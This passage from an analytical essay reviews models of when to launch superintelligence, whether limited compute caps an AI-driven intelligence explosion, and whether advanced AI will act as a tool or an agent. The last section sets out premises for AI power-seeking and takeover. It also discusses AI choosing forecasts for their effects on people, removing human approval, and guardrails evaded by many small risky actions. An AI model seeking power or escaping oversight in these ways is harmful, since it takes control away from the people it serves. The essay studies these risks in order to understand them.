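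In these models, everyone also gets the average gain. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) looks at a household that cannot buy shares in private AI companies. If the winners from AI don't have to compensate everyone else, such a household may want to block AI, even if it would create enough wealth for them to do so.

### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence: Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch an AI far more capable than people. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later.

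In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. The average person alive has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. Superintelligence might cure ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

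Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The benefit in the model doesn't depend on anyone getting richer, so the curvature of utility from consumption makes no difference. The cutoff depends on how much longer people would live. If AI added only 20 years to a remaining life expectancy of 40, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The cutoff is much lower if future generations count too. Eight billion people with 40 years left have 0.32 trillion years of life ahead of them in total, and successful AI would raise this to 11.2 trillion. If later generations will live another 800 trillion years (8 billion people at a time for 100,000 years), and AI would change this number only by killing everyone, the cutoff falls from 97% to 1 − 800.32/811.2, or 1.3%.

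This reversal requires AI to do more for us than for our descendants. If it also gave them 35 times as many years of life, the cutoff would return to 97%. Jones, who does count future people, similarly found that giving the future more weight, by lowering his discount rate, could move the cutoff in either direction. With infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, the cutoff fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI did not change the death rate, but rose from 30% to 91% if AI halved it. The birth rate stays the same in that model, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

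### The option of waiting

People could also wait until AI is safer. In Bostrom's next model, launching AI becomes less risky every year, while about 2.5% of the people now alive die each year. The best time to launch comes when another year of safety work would save fewer of them than would die because of the delay. That happens when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the annual death rate before AI, m₁ is the rate afterwards and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%.

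| Annual reduction in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best wait before launching AI from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after AI is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years, and if extra years of life bring diminishing returns as well, it lengthens to 8.4. The answer is much less stable if safety work achieves nothing and the risk stays at 50%. Discounting at 3% instead of zero then changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching.

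His most detailed models separate the time it takes to build superintelligence from any pause before its release. He assumes that safety work goes fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then test the system itself. So the best plan in these models is usually to build it quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away by default, and the risk is 20% and falling 5% a year. If people could speed up development without limit, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. If safety tests are available, the length of the pause should depend on their results.

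Bostrom adds that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight would favour an earlier date. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful developers, but he says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

An impersonal view can change the best launch time even more than it changes the cutoff. Suppose we care only about whether humanity has a long future, so a delay of a few centuries doesn't matter in itself. Then the only reason not to wait is that something else might cause extinction first. If the chance of that is b a year, and the risk from AI falls at a proportional rate of r a year, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to b / (b + r).

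Suppose launching AI now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and each year of waiting cuts that risk by 1% of its current level. If we count only people now alive, we should launch at once. If other dangers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each year, then on the impersonal view we should wait about 300 years, until the risk from AI is down to 1%. Waiting that long raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 96%. But if the other dangers exceeded about 0.25% a year, launching at once would be best on the impersonal view too.

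*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains why the two views differ so much. An individual has reason to discount the future by their own chance of dying plus the chance of human extinction. A society's discount rate is that sum minus the birth rate, so if births replace deaths, only the risk of extinction is left. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they reduce that risk, as he argued in 2003, but he leaves a full impersonal analysis for later work.

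### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being but largely ignores their other preferences. People alive today may care about generations they will never meet. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

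Readers discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the web forum LessWrong made a similar point, arguing that existing people want their children to have happy lives and that many want the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel. He agreed that wanting the world not to end raises a separate question, which he had set aside.

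The two sides then disagreed about how much people care about the distant future. As evidence that they care little, one side cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people asked directly about extinction did not find it uniquely bad. The other side cited plans to store nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. He is probably right, but people can care less about future people than about existing ones and still care whether there are any.

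Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year. By Bostrom's formula, people now alive would maximise their life expectancy by waiting 8.8 years and launching at a 32% risk. If they would give up 10% of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait nearly 22 years, and the risk would be down to 16%.

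Another objection starts from a footnote where Bostrom suggests that the risk could also represent the share of the population that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would give an average of 42 years each, an improvement on 40 by that measure, but most people would find it monstrous. For anyone who cares about the future at all, a 97% chance of extinction is even worse than the certain death of 97% of people, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

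Bostrom answered that he used the simplest model only to work out when a launch raises life expectancy, not to argue that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also argued that deliberately killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that the lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, and also reasons not to judge a launch by life expectancy alone. The fuller models also treat a risk of extinction as equivalent to the same expected number of separate deaths, although they usually give a lower acceptable risk. Jones's model treats them as equivalent too, and he notes that people who consider extinction worse would want lower cutoffs.

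Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. On LessWrong, Bostrom defended treating what would serve people's interests and who should decide as separate questions. A surgeon can work out a patient's odds and still leave the decision to the patient. But if people have to consent, the odds alone cannot justify building superintelligence.

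Some readers thought the model's alternatives were too narrow, because ordinary medicine might extend life without superintelligence, and people now alive would then lose much less by waiting. Bostrom tests this by letting the death rate fall before launch. The best pause becomes longer, though not dramatically with a 3% discount rate, and a lower rate can make it very long. He doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is, so we can't use the model to work out how much longer people should expect to wait because of it.

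### How a stated assumption can become hidden

Bostrom is open about his choice of whom to count, stating it in his paper's subtitle and abstract and explaining it before the first calculation. On LessWrong he added that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it could be one part of a more complex view, or one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where delegates for rival moral views bargain or vote. Häggström suspects that this makes the argument too easy to defend, because readers will remember the case for speed, while Bostrom can answer any criticism of it by saying he was only working out what follows from one moral view.

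Some of the paper's wording makes this more likely. Its conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, but that sentence doesn't repeat that the analogy holds only if future generations don't count. The subtitle is also easy to misread. As one critic on LessWrong pointed out, existing people care about the future, so a reader could expect "considerations for existing people" to include that concern.

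The assumption becomes harder to see when other people repeat the result. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) omits the words "for Existing People" from the paper's title. It quotes the abstract, so readers who know what "person-affecting stance" means can still recognise the assumption. But people who hear only the 97% figure can't tell that the calculation gives no weight to anyone born after the launch.

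## Does limited computing power stop AI from speeding up its own development?

Any plan to wait until AI is safer depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime. Progress could become very fast if AI systems took over AI research. They would look for better algorithms for training and running AI, which would let the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, who would then find the next improvements sooner. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether this could become a runaway feedback loop without any new hardware. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Tom Davidson and James Tillman discuss why such an explosion would be faster and harder to govern than one that needed new chips and factories.

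The main objection is that researchers have to train and test models to find out what works, which takes computing power, or "compute". If the number of chips stays the same, a million AI researchers will queue for the same machines. They could waste less compute, but only up to a point. The easiest discoveries also tend to come first, so each new one needs more experiments than the last.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

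### How easily can thinking replace experiments?

Economists would answer this question using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which also affects how wages respond to machines. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% compared with the price of compute. A company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is 0, the company can't change the mix, just as a bicycle maker can't save on wheels by buying more frames. Economists call the two inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

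The constant-elasticity production function is a formula in which σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. With compute K and research labour L, it gives total research effort F as:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and ρ is (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

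Suppose compute K and labour L both start at 1 and have equal weights, and labour then grows while compute stays fixed. If ρ is −0.2, the labour term L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as L grows, so research effort F can never exceed 0.5^(−5), or 32 times its starting level. If ρ is zero or positive, F grows without limit as labour grows.

| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | With unlimited labour |
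|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.6 | 96 | 42,000 | No ceiling |

The choice of ρ makes little difference when labour increases tenfold, but an enormous difference when it increases a millionfold. The parameter σ also determines whether there is a ceiling at all, as the curvature of utility does in Jones's models.

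### When would progress explode?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into a model of how algorithms improve. If A is the quality of the algorithms, its rate of improvement is:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1, and a lower value means that researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work. Once AIs can do everything human researchers do, better algorithms increase L, because the same chips can run more copies. Compute for experiments stays fixed.

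In this model, the condition for explosive growth depends on σ. The last column shows the eventual growth pattern once AIs do most of the research, using made-up values of φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5.

| σ | Condition for an explosion | With the made-up values |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Each doubling of A takes 52% longer than the last |
| 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | Each doubling takes 15% longer |
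| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Each doubling takes 13% less time |

If σ is above 1 and the first doubling takes a year, an infinite number of doublings would take less than eight years. Progress would hit physical limits before then, but it could be extremely fast until it did.

If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI. So in their model an explosion is plausible if compute and labour are substitutes, but not if they are complements.

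### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have bought a lot more compute per employee.

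When pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, the companies used about 2.58% more compute per employee. This estimate of σ, 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, is well above 1.

But the largest AI models also grew much larger, and an experiment on a tiny model may not show what will work on a huge one. So Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. They divided a company's research compute by the compute it used for training, which gives the number of full-scale training runs it could do with its research compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

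An invented company shows how the same history can give both answers. It keeps 100 researchers on constant pay. The price of compute falls 10-fold, and the company increases its research compute from 100 units to 4,000. Pay has risen 10-fold relative to the price of compute, and compute per researcher has risen 40-fold, so σ is ln 40 / ln 10, or about 1.6.

Meanwhile, the company's main training run has grown from 300 units of compute to 12,000. The company's research compute is still enough for a third of a full-scale run, as it was at the start. A full-scale run now needs 40 times the compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs four times as much. The company can still afford the same number of full-scale runs per researcher, so σ is zero.

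The company spends four times as much on research compute as it used to, whether we count what it buys in units of compute or in experiments. Units of compute have become cheaper, and people spend more in total on something that gets cheaper when it is a good substitute for something else. Experiments have become more expensive, so the company's higher spending on them suggests that it couldn't do without them.

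The weakest part of the test is the data on research compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, as in the invented example, so the data can't show companies running more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make their near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

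They also suggest doubting the raw-compute estimate because accounting for training compute changed it, which they argue should not have happened if the estimate were right. But they calculated research compute as a third of training compute, so even a correct estimate would probably have changed.

The raw-compute estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and the way prices are calculated. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they adjusted how they calculated compute prices. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold for an explosion to be plausible. Better data may help, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.

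### How far can we trust a ceiling?

Without good data on AI research, some people have borrowed estimates from other parts of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That elasticity corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which implies a ceiling of about six times the current pace.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replies that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to 100. But these estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the supply of labour by thousands or millions.

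Under the formula, doubling the labour raises output by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if ρ is 0. That small gap would be hard to detect in real data, but adding more labour can raise output at most sixfold in the first case and without limit in the second. Economists use the formula largely because it is mathematically convenient, and Davidson points out that nobody has tested it over such a wide range.

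He also expects thinking to replace compute more easily in AI research than in manufacturing:

- Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise production around whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AIs might do this in days or weeks.
- The economic estimates measure the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers would also get smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.
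- AI researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early or avoid large ones altogether. A shortage of compute would have to block all the routes to better AI, not just one.

Davidson concluded that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He defined a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware, and put the chance of one at 10–40%.

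His case against extrapolating is strong, but it also applies to expecting a high ceiling. If we don't know how the function behaves with a million times the labour, we can't assume that it keeps rising. His range for ρ rests partly on his judgement, after talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible. Even so, a ceiling may not offer much reassurance, because at 32 times the current pace, a year's progress in software would take eleven days.

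### Do experiments get cheaper too?

More efficient algorithms can allow more experiments even when chips are scarce. As Davidson points out, if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

We can add this to Whitfill and Wu's equation by multiplying research compute by A, just as they already multiply the compute that runs AI researchers. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A, at least once AIs do nearly all the work. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so F also grows in proportion to A and no longer has a ceiling, even though the number of chips is still fixed. This makes dA/dt proportional to A^(φ+λ), so an explosion requires only that φ + λ is above 1, whatever the value of σ. With the made-up values from earlier, each doubling would take 13% less time than the last, even if ρ were −0.2.

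Computing power becomes a limit again when we count near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms make the main training run and the experiments more powerful by the same proportion, so the number of experiments possible at near-frontier scale doesn't change. The dispute is therefore about whether experiments have to grow with the largest models to remain useful.

Davidson argues that researchers may be able to learn what they need from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments in 2025 than ten years earlier. Yet he sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed. Perhaps rapid growth in the number of researchers made up for the drop in experiments, but that would itself suggest that labour can partly replace them.

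However, some of the most important algorithms help only at large scale. In the podcast, Davidson and Tillman discuss the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a model for each piece of text. AI researchers limited to small experiments might miss the next such idea. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky.

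### Models that leave out one kind of compute

In some models, the choice of inputs determines the answer. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. Compute for experiments is the model's only input to algorithmic progress, so adding AI researchers can't speed it up. The paper notes that this assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

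By contrast, Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) holds the number of chips fixed but includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out compute for experiments, and he says it therefore can't show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion.

An explosion in this model requires two kinds of progress. AI has to become able to do more research tasks, or the tasks that only people can do will hold up everything else. It also has to do its tasks with less compute, or the fixed supply of chips will be spread more and more thinly. Each time the total research done so far doubles, the contribution of each kind of progress has to more than double.

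Tadepalli estimates that doubling research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough for an explosion. The same doubling raises the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold, far more than enough. But the estimates are very uncertain. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, an explosion happened in 49% of draws, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability.

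Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which would make an explosion implausible in Whitfill and Wu's model. But in their model, σ describes how well researchers can replace experiments, and the supply of experiments is fixed. In Tadepalli's, it describes how well one research task can replace another, and the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking. Using an estimate of σ from one model in the other could therefore easily lead to the wrong conclusion. In Tadepalli's model, learning the exact value of σ would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether an explosion happens, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency gains.

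In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include both kinds of compute and estimate the current strength of the whole feedback loop. They measure AI models' capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more compute or people if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and thought it had been increasing recently. Even if the gain reached 15%, a shortage of compute could later weaken the loop.

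### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence about the loop in practice comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

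The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

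So AI is already speeding up AI research, probably by a lot. But the software-only claim is about what would happen with no new chips, and Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. That leaves open how much of the acceleration came from growth in the compute Anthropic used for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic's research compute probably grew a lot, because a company whose researchers produce more ideas with AI's help has good reason to buy more compute to test them. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also uses K times as much research compute, progress becomes K times as fast, but AI's direct contribution is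 only 55% of that on a logarithmic scale. This reduces METR's figure for AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%. If research compute had kept growing at its earlier rate, AI would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast, instead of accounting for most of a 1.9-fold increase. However, Tadepalli inferred the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives and did not measure it.

The acceleration so far is too small to show whether there is a ceiling, even if AI caused all of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more productive researchers must have become for overall progress to double in speed. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so she estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in a Cobb–Douglas function, that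 takes 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises this to perhaps 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

With a different ρ, we get a different range for the labour needed to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast:

| ρ | Ceiling on the pace of progress | Increase in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 5 to 22 times |
| −0.2 | 32 | 4.5 to 12 times |
| 0 | None | 4 to 9 times |
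| 0.2 | None | 3.7 to 7.4 times |

According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. These numbers are so rough that the reported gain could be consistent with a ceiling of six, a ceiling of 32 or no ceiling.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a good reason to expect progress at Anthropic to get faster still. It is weaker evidence about a world without new chips, since a company that can keep adding compute may never reach the limit that a fixed supply would impose. Outsiders also can't examine METR's reasoning on this point, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

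## Is advanced AI a tool or an agent?

The danger of fast progress depends on what the resulting AI does. A system that only answers questions leaves people to decide what to do with the answers, while one that acts by itself could cause harm before anyone noticed. Severin Field's survey of AI experts found that they roughly divide into those who see advanced AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent.

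Tool AI is AI modelled as something that produces outputs for a person who decides and acts. Agent AI is AI modelled as something that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of goals. These definitions combine three questions: who chooses the action, who carries it out, and whether the system keeps a goal from one step to the next. The answers can come apart:

| System | Who chooses | Who carries it out | Does it keep a goal across steps? |
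|---|---|---|---|
| Map that displays three routes | Person | Person | No |
| Satnav that a driver always obeys | System | Person | Yes, it reroutes after a missed turn |
| Stability control in a car | System | System | No, it reacts to each skid |
| Factory robot repeating a fixed routine | Person | System | No |
| Coding assistant that needs approval for each command | Both | System | Yes |

The obeyed satnav determines where the car goes without touching the wheel, while stability control works the brakes by itself but has no destination.

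"Goal" is also a loose word, since we can describe almost any process as having one. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, an online reading-group discussion, suggests that even Google Maps has the goal of making the pixels on a screen show the shortest route. But that goal concerns almost nothing else in the world. Having such a narrow goal may be a better mark of a tool than having no goal, because it gives the system little reason to change anything else.

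### Which premises need an agent?

The argument that advanced AI will seek power has about six premises, and only some of them hold for a tool:

| Premise | Does it hold for a tool? |
|---|---|
| The AI ranks actions by their predicted effects on the world | Yes, if it makes plans |
| Its ranking differs from what people would want | Possibly |
| Resources and control help with almost any goal | Yes |
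| The AI carries out the action it ranks highest | No |
| The AI keeps pursuing the same goal over many steps | No |
| The AI can overcome people who try to stop it | No, unless people act for it |

The argument needs all six premises, so it fails for a tool. But a tool can still be dangerous, because some of the premises apply to it. A tool with a badly chosen scoring rule could rank a plan for seizing power first, and someone might follow it.

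Writers on AI risk have sometimes defined AI as an agent. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AIs would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. He defined an AI as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", a definition that excludes tools.

### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a small research group that aimed to make superintelligent AI safe. In the part of his critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the group simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

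Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and nothing in that process would lead it to trick the driver into taking that route. Karnofsky thought advanced AI would probably work as a tool too, because nearly all existing software could work that way. A powerful tool might also help researchers work out how to build a safe agent.

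He expected people to object that competition would push someone into building an agent anyway. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do so would probably also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy would be security measures to stop such people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that "just make suggestions" leaves the hard part of the program unwritten, however safe it sounds in English. A planner that outdoes people has to search an enormous number of possibilities by methods of its own, and people may be unable to check what it finds. If it proposes a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, nobody can confirm by inspection that the protein will fold as predicted. If its designers required explanations that people understand and believe, the program would be choosing what to tell people based on how it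 would affect them.

Suppose a tool forecasts whether a bank will fail, and its designers score it on accuracy. If it forecasts survival, it will be right 90% of the time. If it forecasts failure, it will be right 99% of the time, because depositors will respond by withdrawing their money. A tool that picks the forecast most likely to be correct will therefore forecast failure, and so ruin a bank that would probably have survived. A commenter on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, raised this danger of self-fulfilling predictions.

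The bank is in danger only if the program accounts for how people will react to its answer. Designers could instead have it forecast what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. That works for many questions, but an adviser that ignores people's reactions will often give bad advice, because a plan is no use if nobody will follow it. Karnofsky was right that leaving out the instruction to act removes some of the danger, but Yudkowsky showed that some remains and that it grows as the advice becomes harder to check.

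### Would people settle for advice?

Even if tools are safer, people may not want them. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without the user's approval. A computer moves data around its memory, and a car adjusts its own fuel mix. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, turned this into a general argument that agents will beat tools on both economics and performance.

The economic argument is that people slow machines down, and by a larger factor as the machines get faster. Suppose a trading decision takes two seconds, one for the program and one for the person who approves it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If the program becomes 100 times faster, a decision takes 1.01 seconds with the person and 0.01 without, so removing the person makes the process 101 times as fast.

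People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch mistakes. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The performance argument is that a system learns better when it can choose actions, such as which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to giving advice. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to do this.

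An agent's speed is an advantage only if its actions are worth taking. An action that gains $1 but has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000 loses $4 on average, and an agent that takes it 100 times as often loses money 100 times as fast. So where mistakes are expensive and a person can catch them, companies have good reason to prefer a tool. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow the switch to agents. But the company deploying an agent may not bear the whole loss. If it pays only $500 of the $5,000 and others pay the rest, the same action earns the company 50 cents on average.

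A tool can also turn into an agent gradually. A systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post described writing programs that answer a question, then letting them act once their answers prove reliable. Karnofsky's definition shows why this is easy. If calculating and acting are separate steps, a programmer can turn an agent into a tool by changing the second step, and anyone with access to the tool can change it back.

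### Three later alternatives to the single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that researchers had based their picture of AI on an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a chip. Some services would develop new services, so AI could improve rapidly without any single system rewriting itself. Agents could still exist as products, but progress in AI wouldn't depend on them.

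Drexler describes the individual services well, but someone or something still has to decide which ones to run and what to do with the results. If people decide, they become the bottleneck Gwern describes. If another service decides, the whole collection may choose actions, carry them out and keep a goal across steps, even though no single service does.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, even when it does much of the work. In their account, control comes from outside the AI system, through limited permissions, monitoring, audits, and the money businesses lose when their systems misbehave. They also argue that the important property is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence alone doesn't confer it.

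Their evidence that organisations will be careful comes partly from about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more ambitious hospital program for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases, which illustrates why organisations benefit from being cautious.

The strongest reply comes from the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that the least cautious users will set the pace. To adopt sepsis software, a hospital had to hold long meetings, make an official decision and train its doctors. But doctors mostly took up chatbots without involving their institutions, and one study found that 76% had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The users who matter most in their scenario are AI companies, governments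 and armed forces, and AI companies face little regulation when they use their own systems. (The two groups have since written a joint article on where they agree.)

The figure for doctors is evidence against slow adoption, but weaker evidence that people will give up control, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is still using it as a tool. AI companies are a better example for the AI Futures Project because they can gain a great deal from letting AI do research unsupervised.

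Also in 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and several colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They intended the system to describe the world accurately and have no goals about how the world should be. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

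This deals directly with the problem of the bank forecast, if researchers can train a system whose answers don't depend on their effects. But a person could make the system the core of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out each answer. The guardrail also has to account for risk that adds up across actions. If it allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could run a risk of nearly 1% a day without any single action exceeding the limit.

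### RAND's two worlds

The choice between tools and agents can also settle an economic forecast. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared a Tool World, where AI only helps people, with an Agent World, where it can replace them. With capital K, technology A and H human workers, output Y in Tool World is:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

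In Agent World there are also N agents, each doing the work of ω people:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

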